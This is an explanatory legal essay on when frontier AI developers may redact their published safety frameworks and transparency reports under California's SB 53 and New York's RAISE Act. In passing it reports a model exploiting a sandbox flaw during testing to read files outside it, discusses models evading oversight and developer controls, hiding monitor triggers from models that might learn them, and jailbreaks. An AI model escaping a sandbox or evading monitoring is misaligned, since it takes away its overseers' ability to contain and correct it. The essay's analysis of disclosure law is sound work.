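# Redaction rights and duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

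## What must frontier AI developers publish in California and New York?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) require companies that develop the most powerful AI models to publish an account of how they look for catastrophic dangers and what they do about them. Both state laws allow a company to redact information from what it publishes on certain grounds. The company must then tell readers what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the removed information for five years.

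The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom announced the signing of California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers would agree to amend it in 2026. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that follows California's law closely, often word for word. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so only California's duties are binding until then.

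Major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily before either law was passed. The California legislature acknowledged this in the findings that open SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI legislation. It objected that not all of the developers reported consistently or fully enough. While publication was voluntary, a company could leave out a detail it thought too sensitive without explaining why. A legal duty to publish takes away some of that freedom, so the law has to provide for information that would do harm if made public. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom noted that the expert report behind SB 53 had recommended balancing transparency against considerations such as security risks. SB 53 does this partly by permitting redaction and partly by sending some information to a state agency instead of to the public.

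### Who the laws cover

Coverage under both laws depends first on whether a model is a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that is trained on a broad range of data and can be adapted to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model that starts below the threshold can later cross it.

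A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model or begun to train one, whether or not the model has been released. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a small laboratory controlled by a high-revenue conglomerate counts as "large". A start-up with an enormous model but little revenue does not, and it has to publish much less.

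The laws differ slightly in scope. The rewritten RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited New York universities engaged in academic research. SB 53 has neither limit. The territorial difference probably matters little for a company that offers its models online across the United States.

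Both laws are concerned with catastrophic risk, and they define it in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
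- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Even when the harm would be great enough, the definition excludes risks from information that the public could already find, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by the model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

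This definition shapes the documents and explains why they may need redaction. The laws require developers to write about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not about biased outputs or small-scale fraud. A candid account of how close a model came to helping someone make a pathogen could itself help someone make one.

### The two published documents

The frontier AI framework is the general document. It describes a developer's procedures and does not report on any particular model. Only large frontier developers have to write one, and they must also follow it and post it conspicuously on their websites. It has to cover ten topics:

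1. how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice;
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them;
3. the mitigations it applies on the strength of those assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
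5. its use of third parties to assess the risks and test the mitigations;
6. how it revisits the framework, and how it decides that a modified model has changed enough to need fresh disclosures;
7. how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that makes sure all of this happens;
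10. how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the bill passed, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. New York's wording is slightly more demanding. In California the framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" the ten topics, while in New York it "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. In *Comparison of California’s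 SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck suggests that the change of verb may make no practical difference. The added words "in detail" seem more likely to matter. A developer that describes its approach in general terms may have nothing sensitive to redact, and New York's text leaves less room for general descriptions.

A developer must publish a separate transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, before or when it deploys the model. Every frontier developer, large or not, must include seven items: its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Developers probably have little reason to redact much of this, since most of it would appear in ordinary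 product literature.

The sensitive material is in the summaries that large frontier developers must add. These cover the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. Any developer may include all this in a longer document such as a system card, the technical report that many AI companies already issue with a new model.

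To "deploy" a model here means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access that a developer gives mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is.

### What goes to the state in confidence

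Both laws separately require a large frontier developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. In California, the summary goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). In New York, it will go to an office within the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office), which National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) calls the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Summaries are due every three months by default. A developer can set another reasonable schedule itself in California but will need the DFS office's agreement in New York.

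Developers must explain publicly, under the tenth topic of the framework, how they assess the risk from internal use, but they give the results to the state in confidential summaries. The transparency report does not seem to have to summarise these assessments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal from public disclosure among the changes that had narrowed the bill, and explained that confidential summaries to Cal OES would replace them. Gluck's chart lists them as a required part of the transparency report, which appears to be a mistake. It may come from a very broad reading of the duty to summarise assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework, since the framework covers internal use.

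Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents through the same channel. A critical safety incident is one of four things: tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury; or a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California requires the report within 15 days of discovery. New York will require it within 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

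Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers submit both kinds of filing confidentially. Both states exempt these filings from their public records laws. The California legislature wrote in the statute that it did so because releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Does the redaction clause allow redaction? |
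|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Yes |
| Transparency report: basic items | All frontier developers | The public | Yes |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | Large frontier developers | The public | Yes |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Cal OES or the DFS office | No |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Cal OES or the DFS office | No |

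The last column depends on the wording of the redaction clause, which in both laws begins "When a frontier developer publishes documents to comply with this section". California's clause is subdivision (f) of section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, and the duty to send internal-use summaries to Cal OES is subdivision (d) of the same section. The clause does not cover those summaries, because a developer must "transmit" them to Cal OES, whereas it must "publish" its framework and its transparency report on its website. The legislature seems to have meant the distinction, because the provision on civil penalties refers to documents that the law requires a developer to publish or transmit, as if these were different acts. The second half of the clause supports the same reading, since it requires the developer to describe a redaction in the "published version" of the document,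 and a confidential filing has no published version. Incident reports are also excluded because the duty to make them is in a different section.

New York's layout makes the point more easily. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) puts the published documents and the redaction clause in section 1421 of the General Business Law and moves both kinds of confidential filing to section 1422. (The drafters did leave a stray reference behind: the exemption from the public records law still describes the internal-use reports as filings under section 1421, presumably because the California text had them in the same section as the framework.)

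A developer need not give the state every detail, since an internal-use filing is only a summary that the developer writes. But the redaction clause doesn't cover these filings, so a developer that wanted to black out part of one would need other legal authority. The laws protect sensitive information in these filings by restricting who may read it. Cal OES must limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know, and the DFS office must limit it to authorised staff.

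### The redaction clause in outline

A frontier developer "may make redactions" to the documents it publishes, and nothing in the text requires it to ask an official first. This applies to every frontier developer, although those below the revenue threshold have little to redact.

A test limits the permission. The redactions must be "necessary" to serve one of five purposes:

- to protect the developer's trade secrets;
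- to protect the developer's cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with any federal or state law.

Both statutes contain all five items on this list, but guides to them often shorten it. Gluck lists only trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Another law firm alert, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, leaves out compliance with other laws.

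A developer that redacts a document must state the "character and justification" of the redaction in any published version and keep the unredacted information for five years. The explanation is required only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction," so a developer need not give so much detail that it reveals what was removed.

New York's version, subdivision 5 of section 1421, matches California's almost word for word. Where California's text has "the frontier developer", "those documents" and "the redaction", New York's has "such frontier developer", "such documents" and "such redaction". The test, the five grounds, both duties and the five-year period are identical, so an argument about what the words mean in one state can also be made in the other, though each state's courts are free to interpret them differently.

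## How strict is the test for a redaction, and what do the security grounds cover?

Whether a redaction is lawful depends mostly on the word "necessary". California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, permits redactions "that are necessary to protect" trade secrets or one of three kinds of security, "or to comply with any federal or state law". Neither state defines "necessary", so its meaning has to come from ordinary usage and the rest of each statute.

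### What "necessary" demands

A redaction is necessary, in the ordinary sense of the word, to protect something if publishing the passage would put it at risk and removing less would not keep it safe. A developer fails this test if it removes facts that are already public, because the removal protects nothing. It also fails if it removes a paragraph when removing one number would have been enough.

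The word "necessary" gives developers less room to redact than "appropriate" or "reasonable" would have. "Appropriate" would have covered almost any redaction that seemed sensible, and "reasonable" any that a careful company might choose, even if another careful company would have published the same passage. Under "necessary", a developer's case for a redaction is weaker if a rival has published the same kind of information and come to no harm.

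The legislature used weaker words elsewhere in SB 53. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a developer updates its framework "as appropriate" and may file its internal-use summaries on "another reasonable schedule". It is also not liable for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was "reasonable under the circumstances". Courts commonly presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words in the same statute.

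New York's drafters changed "necessary" to "reasonable" in one provision but kept "necessary" when they copied California's redaction clause. California orders Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict access to internal-use reports, while the matching sentence in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires "all reasonable precautions". This suggests that the drafters saw a difference between the two words. The evidence is only modest, since they were easing a burden on a state agency and may not have been thinking about redactions at all.

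A developer's lawyers could reply that American courts have not always read "necessary" strictly. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that Congress's power to make "necessary and proper" laws covers laws that are useful for a legitimate end. Part of its reasoning was that the Constitution uses the stronger phrase "absolutely necessary" elsewhere. The redaction clause has no such adverb, although SB 53's drafters used one in providing that the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract.

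A California court would probably require a real and specific need for a redaction, but not proof that publication would certainly cause harm. SB 53 favors a slightly stricter test because it directs courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature declared that it intended to create more transparency. Exceptions to the duty to publish should therefore be fairly narrow, though developers could answer that public safety is also one of the act's purposes. New York's legislature declared the same intent but did not direct courts to construe its act liberally.

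Law firms differ in how strict they make the test sound. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) puts the California clause under the heading "narrow redactions" and tells clients they may redact "only as necessary", although the word "only" is not in the statute. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises preparing for "justifiable redactions", which sounds more like redactions a company could defend if asked. Kilpatrick Townsend's description seems closer to the statutory text.

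### Who applies the test

A developer decides for itself whether a redaction meets the test, and no official has to approve the decision in advance. New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to get the DFS office's agreement before filing its internal-use summaries less often, but the redaction clause has no similar requirement.

The clause permits redactions that "are necessary", without adding anything like "in the developer's judgment", so the developer's own opinion doesn't settle whether a redaction is allowed. The good-faith defence doesn't apply either, because both laws limit it to false or misleading statements. On the face of the text, a company that makes a redaction it sincerely but wrongly thinks is necessary has therefore published a document that does not comply.

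In California, a large frontier developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Neither state's penalty provision covers frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

Neither law requires a company to get a second opinion on its redactions before it publishes, but a company can choose to. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), issued before SB 53 took effect, describes one way to do this. The AI company showed the full text to an internal review team and to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

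New York may still make the test more precise, because the DFS office will be able to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the RAISE Act. California's responsible agency has no similarly broad power, according to DWT. Cal OES can make regulations that let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, but SB 53 doesn't let it define when a redaction is necessary. A fuller definition in California would have to come from the courts or the legislature.

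### How much text a redaction may remove

The word "necessary" in the clause describes the redactions, not the document, so each redaction has to be necessary. A developer can't remove whatever it likes on the grounds that its report is dangerous as a whole. The clause also refers to a developer that "redacts information in a document", which supports this reading because it makes each piece of information the natural unit to test.

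Suppose a transparency report describes a biology test, gives the model's score and quotes one laboratory step that the model got right. If the step is the only dangerous part, the developer may remove it but must leave the description and the score.

A developer sometimes has to redact more than the sensitive detail itself, because readers can work out what is missing. If a table gives five scores and their average, blacking out one score does not hide it, since anyone can calculate it from the other four and the average. The developer would also have to remove the average or a second score. In prose, several sentences that are harmless on their own may together identify a supplier or a weakness. A developer could remove a whole section for this reason, but it would need to explain why the parts that look harmless would reveal the rest.

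The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so Anthropic removed the appendix's title as well as its text. Under the statutory test, a developer would need a reason for removing the title too. But Anthropic may not have been relying on the statute. It issued the report under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which its *Voluntary Commitments* describes as a voluntary safety policy, and it has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. The redactions in these reports show what one company thinks is too sensitive to publish, but they are not clear examples of redaction under the law.

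### The developer's own cybersecurity

In both laws, the cybersecurity ground covers only the developer that publishes the document. California's phrase is "the frontier developer's cybersecurity", and New York's is "such frontier developer's cybersecurity". SB 53's drafters chose broader wording for Cal OES's annual report on safety incidents, which must not include anything that would compromise the cybersecurity of "a frontier developer", meaning any frontier developer.

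The ground most clearly applies to the part of the framework that explains how a developer protects unreleased model weights. A developer could justify removing the settings of its intrusion alarms, the location of the servers that hold the weights, or an account of a weakness it has not yet fixed. It would struggle to justify removing the fact that it restricts access to the weights, because any competent attacker would assume that. Anthropic's February report has an appendix of about two pages on model-weight security, with an overview and a section on notable controls, so a developer can evidently publish something useful on the subject without revealing details that would help an attacker.

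The security grounds don't cover harm to a developer's reputation. If a developer had a break-in last year and has since closed the gap, an account of it may embarrass the company and worry its customers, but it usually won't help the next intruder. But a redaction may be justified if the account would reveal how the company detected the intrusion and the company still uses that method.

Flaws in other people's software fall outside the ground too, which matters because developers now test how well their models find and exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report of 1 September on the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes a test named after version 147 of the Firefox web browser and another named after OSS-Fuzz, a project that looks for bugs in open-source programs. If a model found an unknown flaw in a browser during such a test, publishing it before the browser's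 maker fixed it could expose millions of users. The redaction would have to rest on public safety, because the developer's own systems might be safe.

The same card reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain a model during a test, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. It was able to disclose the incident without explaining in that summary how the exploit worked. A developer that wanted to withhold the method could cite cybersecurity if the sandbox was its own, but would need to cite public safety if the sandbox was a partner's, unless the same flaw also exposed the developer's own systems.

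The redaction clause is harder to apply to suppliers and sister companies. A developer that keeps its weights in a cloud company's data centre can surely treat that data centre's defences as part of its own cybersecurity, since a break-in there could lead to the theft of the weights. But a weakness in an unrelated business of its parent company is harder to describe as "the frontier developer's". Under both laws, affiliates' revenue counts towards whether a developer is large, but the redaction clause doesn't mention affiliates.

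It is also unclear under both laws whether "cybersecurity" includes defences against the developer's own model. The framework has to cover the risk that a model evades oversight, and a developer may monitor its models. Anthropic's February report has entries for monitoring the code changes that its models propose and internal use of its coding tool. A developer might want to conceal exactly what triggers such a monitor, both from outsiders and from future models that could learn it from published text. Redacting those details seems to fit the cybersecurity ground if the term means protecting computer systems from unauthorised action by anyone or anything. If it means protecting them only from human intruders, the developer would have to rely on public safety instead. I think the broader reading is better only to the extent that the framework itself treats evasion by a model as a security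 problem.

### Public safety

The public safety ground is wider. The people in danger don't have to be the developer's customers or be in California or New York, and the harm doesn't have to reach the scale of a catastrophic risk. A detail that might help someone poison five people could qualify, even though the laws' definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

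Biological tests are the standard example. Large frontier developers have to summarise risk assessments, some of which test whether a model can help with dangerous laboratory work. Anthropic's September card gives scores and thresholds for these tests but not the questions. On two long virology tasks, which the card calls only Task 1 and Task 2, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. In a test of designing DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order, it met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens.

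The card also reports how biology and chemistry experts rated the model's help in developing attack scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. The scenarios themselves are not in the card. Anthropic left this material out when it wrote the summary and didn't mark it as redacted, but the division is a good guide to what necessity would allow, because the questions and answers could help an attacker, while the scores mostly help others judge the risk.

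Anthropic redacted some passages from its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. Besides a commercial reason, it said that it expected the full text to reveal information that would "directly increase misuse-related risk". The word "directly" sets a sensible standard for redactions made on public safety grounds, although the statutes don't contain it. Under that standard, a company couldn't justify redacting an alarming result by arguing that publishing it might encourage someone to try something.

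A developer might still argue that even an overall conclusion, such as "our model can help a novice with a known biological weapon", tells malicious people which product to use. But Anthropic published a similar conclusion in its card, judging that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. Its decision doesn't bind other companies, and it may have been confident in its safeguards. Still, the publication makes it harder for a rival to show that hiding a similar conclusion is necessary.

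Whether public safety justifies redacting a safeguard failure can change with time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on those chats for eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026. Public safety would have been a poor reason to hide the gap at that point, because it was already closed and nobody could exploit it. It would have been a better reason while the gap was open, when a precise description could have told people where to find an unfiltered model.

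Neither law expressly requires a developer to restore redacted text once the reason for the redaction has expired. The clause permits redactions "when a frontier developer publishes documents", which suggests that a redaction has to be necessary on the day of publication. If the developer later publishes a modified framework, it has to apply the test again. But it may never publish a second version of a transparency report for an old model, so that text could stay redacted.

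A developer may want to redact test questions because future models could learn the answers from published copies, and the test would then no longer measure anything. Preserving a test is not on the list of grounds, but a developer could argue that the public is less safe if a test for dangerous abilities stops working. That argument is quite persuasive for a test of weapons knowledge, but an ordinary coding test is too remotely connected with public safety. The public safety ground is easier to apply to jailbreaks, which are methods for getting past a model's safeguards. It fits a jailbreak that still works and isn't public, but probably not one already circulating online, unless the report would make it much easier to use.

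### The national security of the United States

A private company may redact a passage for national security even if no government body has classified it. The clause refers only to "the national security of the United States" and doesn't require an agency to have asked for secrecy, or even to know about the information.

The practical reason for this is that an AI company can discover something dangerous before any official has seen it. If the government had to designate the information as sensitive first, the company could withhold it before then only on some other ground. But a company often can't judge national security risks well by itself. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says that information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that evaluating the risks is "challenging for a private company acting alone". Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration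 (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, to assess its models.

The partnership shows what a developer can publish and what it might have to hold back. Anthropic, the NNSA and the department's laboratories also built a classifier, a program that sorts worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that it was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* adds that the classifier was based on the NNSA's list of risk indicators, and that the developers validated it with more than 300 artificial prompts. The NNSA then checked whether it had judged those prompts correctly.

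A transparency report could give all of those facts. The indicators themselves are a much better candidate for redaction, because a weapons programme that knew them could phrase its questions to avoid them. The same is true of any test answers that revealed whether a model had found a real design secret. The developer could still say that the NNSA took part in an assessment, and in most cases it could describe the result in general terms.

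A developer could not use the national security ground merely because a government customer would dislike publicity. Not everything about government work is a matter of national security, and the existence of such work is evidently not always secret. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that by August 2025 Anthropic had been working with the NNSA for over a year on how to deploy its model Claude safely in top secret settings. Anthropic's February risk report also has a section on Claude Gov, a version of the model for government customers.

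The difficult cases are about competition with other countries. A developer might argue that the United States is safer if its AI companies stay ahead of foreign rivals, so any detail that could help a rival threatens national security. This argument would cover nearly every technical fact in a report. The main obstacle to it is the word "necessary", which would require the developer to connect the particular passage with a particular security loss. That connection is plausible for a technique that would help a foreign intelligence service steal model weights, but much less so for a low test score if the company would have published a higher one.

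A state attorney general could find such claims hard to assess. Governor Newsom wrote in his signing message that oversight touching on national security "involves joint work with the federal government" (quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). The redaction clause does not provide for that work. A state lawyer who doubted a claim might need help from a federal agency that had no duty to give it and might prefer the passage to stay hidden.

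The national security ground also covers only the United States. If a developer tests a model with an allied government, a danger to that ally's security does not by itself justify a redaction. The developer would have to show that disclosure also threatened American security or put the public at risk. It will often be able to show a risk to the public, since the public safety ground has no territorial limit.

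### Compliance with federal or state law

The last ground applies only when another law requires secrecy, not when it merely allows it. A redaction is "necessary" to comply with a law only if the developer would break that law by publishing the information.

The simplest example is classified information that a company's employees learned through a security clearance. Another is data about the design of nuclear weapons. The federal Atomic Energy Act restricts the disclosure of certain data of this kind, and the government has long taken the view that this includes data produced by private people. A privacy statute might also forbid a developer from naming someone whose medical details came up in a safety incident. To comply, the developer would need to remove the name but usually not the account of the incident.

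By contrast, a developer couldn't cite California's public records law as a reason to redact its framework. The law's exemption for confidential filings covers only records that the state holds, and it doesn't forbid the developer from publishing the same facts.

The phrase "any federal or state law" covers the laws of other American states but not foreign law. This could matter to companies that write one set of documents for several countries. Anthropic's September card notes that its compliance framework serves both SB 53 and a European code of practice for AI. If a European privacy rule forbade a developer to identify an outside tester, that rule would not justify redacting the name. The developer would have to rely on another ground or, more simply, write the report without the name, since the laws require it to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

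A confidentiality contract isn't a listed ground for redaction either. Developers sign such contracts with evaluators, suppliers and customers, and an evaluator may have good commercial reasons to keep its questions secret. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that helped test Mythos 5.1, has given one of its design challenges to 57 people since 2018, and publishing the details could spoil it for the next candidate. The trade secrets ground doesn't clearly cover such secrets, because it protects only the developer's own.

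SB 53 contains good evidence that the legal-compliance ground does not cover contractual promises. The act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government entity. There would have been little need for that rule if every contract already counted as "law". The legislature evidently considered contracts and made an exception only for federal ones. A developer could argue that keeping a contractual promise complies with state law because state law enforces contracts, but this reading would let a company escape the duty to publish by signing a contract.

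A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law* mentions this exception but omits the important word "strictly". A contract strictly conflicts with a duty to publish a test result if it forbids the developer to publish it, but not if it only lets the developer keep the result confidential, because the developer can then comply with both.

Where the federal-contract exception applies, SB 53 does not apply to the extent of the conflict, so a developer might not have to tell readers that something is missing. A developer that redacts under the redaction clause must still tell them, as far as secrecy allows. New York's amendment has no exception for federal contracts. If a federal contract required silence, a developer there would have to show that national security or another listed ground made the redaction necessary, or argue that federal law overrides the state's.

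## What counts as a trade secret, and could the states have required its publication?

Trade secrets are the first ground for redaction in both laws, and the only one that protects a developer's commercial interests. The term is not among the twelve defined in California's act, as reproduced by AGORA, or the sixteen defined in the rewritten RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate. New York's first version did define it. A court would have to look elsewhere for the meaning, and courts in the two states would start with different sources.

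### Three definitions

California has adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that almost every state has enacted in some form. Section 3426.1 of the Civil Code defines a trade secret as information that meets two conditions. It must have "independent economic value, actual or potential" because it isn't generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The section's examples include methods, techniques, processes and programs. The definition applies only to its own title of the Civil Code, but a California court would very probably use it for SB 53 too, because nothing in SB 53 suggests that the legislature meant anything unusual by this familiar legal term.

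New York never adopted the uniform act. Its courts still rely on the *Restatement of Torts* (1939), a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute. The *Restatement* describes a trade secret as a formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it a chance to gain an advantage over competitors who don't know or use it. In *Ashland Management v. Janien* (1993), New York's highest court applied that description with six factors:

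1. how widely people outside the business know the information;
2. how widely employees and others involved in the business know it;
3. what the business does to guard it;
4. how valuable it is to the business and its competitors;
5. how much effort or money the business spent developing it;
6. how easily others could properly acquire or duplicate it.

A New York court weighs these factors together, although information that isn't secret at all can't qualify.

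Federal law defines trade secrets in section 1839 of title 18 of the United States Code. The definition resembles California's, but it excludes information that others could readily work out by proper means. California's legislature left out that exclusion when it adopted the uniform act, though a defendant there can still raise the point as a defence.

| | California | New York | Federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
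| Value | Actual or potential value from secrecy | Advantage over competitors | Actual or potential value from secrecy |
| Secrecy | Reasonable efforts | Weighed among the six factors | Reasonable measures |
| Must the business use the information? | No | Traditionally, yes, and continuously | No |
| What if others could easily work it out? | Not part of the definition | Counts against protection | Rules out protection |

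The third row could matter most for safety documents. The *Restatement* treats a trade secret as something for "continuous use" in running a business, and it excludes information about single events, such as the terms of a secret bid or the date a company has set for releasing a new model. In *Lehman v. Dow Jones* (1986), a federal appeals court applying New York law held that information a deal-finder had gathered about a possible takeover was not a trade secret, largely because it was his product and not something he used to run his business. The uniform act dropped the continuous-use requirement so that a company could protect an idea it had not yet used.

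The usual presumption is that a legislature using a term with a settled meaning in its own state's courts adopts that meaning, which favours New York's definition here. A developer could argue that New York's legislature copied the redaction clause from California and so must have wanted California's meaning. Even if New York's definition applies, the older requirement may have little force, because federal judges in New York often treat state and federal trade secret claims as nearly the same.

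There is also a practical reason to expect the stricter definition to govern, since a developer will normally post one transparency report for the whole country. Once New York's law applies in January 2027, any redaction in that report will have to be lawful in both states. A developer could publish a fuller version for New York, but Californians could read that version too.

### Applying the definitions to a safety report

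A developer uses a *capability threshold*, such as a certain score on a virology test, for model after model, so the threshold would satisfy even New York's requirement of continuous use. But it probably isn't valuable enough to qualify as a trade secret, because a rival can choose its own thresholds and gains little by learning someone else's. Anthropic has published some of its thresholds. A developer would have a better case if the threshold revealed something else, such as the performance it expects from a model it hasn't announced, though the secret would then be the expected performance rather than the threshold.

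A *test score* is the item most likely to count as a trade secret in one state but not the other. A rival might pay to know, before a model's release, how well the model finds software flaws, so an unpublished score has at least potential value under California's definition. In New York, the score looks like information about a single event, like the terms of a bid, and so may not qualify.

In both states, a developer must publish the report by the day it deploys the model. From then on, rivals can usually run the same sort of test themselves, which weakens any claim that the score is a trade secret. They can't if the score came from a private test or from an internal-only version of the model without its safeguards. A Californian developer could make a serious claim to keep such a score secret if it could name a competitive use for it.

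An *evaluation method* is the best candidate of the five. Suppose a developer spends a year building simulated company networks to test whether a model can break into them, and runs every new model through them. The networks are secret, expensive and in continuous use, and a competitor that obtained them would save a year's work, so they should qualify everywhere. But the secret would cover only the parts that competitors don't know. The developer could not claim that testing models on simulated networks is itself a secret, because the technique is common.

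A similar division applies to the *description of a safeguard*. Many developers screen conversations with classifiers, so disclosing that a company does this reveals nothing valuable. The data that trained the classifier, or a cheap way of running it on every conversation, could well be a trade secret in both states. Users can sometimes work out how a safeguard behaves by probing it, and the law generally treats reverse engineering as a proper way to discover a secret. A feature that outsiders could easily discover this way would not qualify as a trade secret under the federal definition, and the ease of discovery would count against it in New York. California's definition would leave the developer more room to argue.

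A developer might claim the results of a *failed mitigation* as a trade secret. Suppose it removes virology papers from its training data, spends four months retraining a model, and finds that the model can still answer dangerous questions. A rival that knew this could skip the experiment. Under the official comment to the uniform act, negative results of this kind can have commercial value, so the finding could qualify in California. In New York, the developer would have to explain how it continuously uses the finding after abandoning the technique. It might answer that it uses the finding whenever it decides what to try next, but that stretches the *Restatement*'s wording.

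This example is awkward for the public because the bare conclusion ("we tried this and it failed") is the valuable part, whereas with an evaluation method, a developer can usually publish the conclusion and keep the details secret. The problem is smaller if the developer still relies on the mitigation despite its weakness. Competitors would learn little from an admission that a widely used safeguard sometimes fails. The developer's main reason to withhold it would be embarrassment, which is not a ground for redaction, or public safety, which is a separate ground from trade secrecy.

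### Secrets that belong to an evaluator

The redaction clause covers "the frontier developer's trade secrets", so an outside evaluator's methods don't obviously qualify. If a biosecurity company designs a test and runs it for a developer, any trade secret in the test ordinarily belongs to the biosecurity company.

A developer with a contractual right to use the test could still argue that the secret is partly its own, because the federal definition of an "owner" includes someone with a licence in a trade secret. That argument wouldn't help a developer that only received the results.

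The ground that allows redactions to comply with other laws may offer a better answer. A promise of confidentiality is not a "law", but trade secret statutes forbid a company to disclose another's secret without consent when it learned the secret under a duty of confidence. If publishing the evaluator's test would break such a statute, a redaction would be necessary to comply with it, though this argument works only for real trade secrets. A court would probably hesitate to read a transparency law as forcing one company to destroy another's property, even if someone objected that the argument is circular because a disclosure that SB 53 requires can hardly be wrongful.

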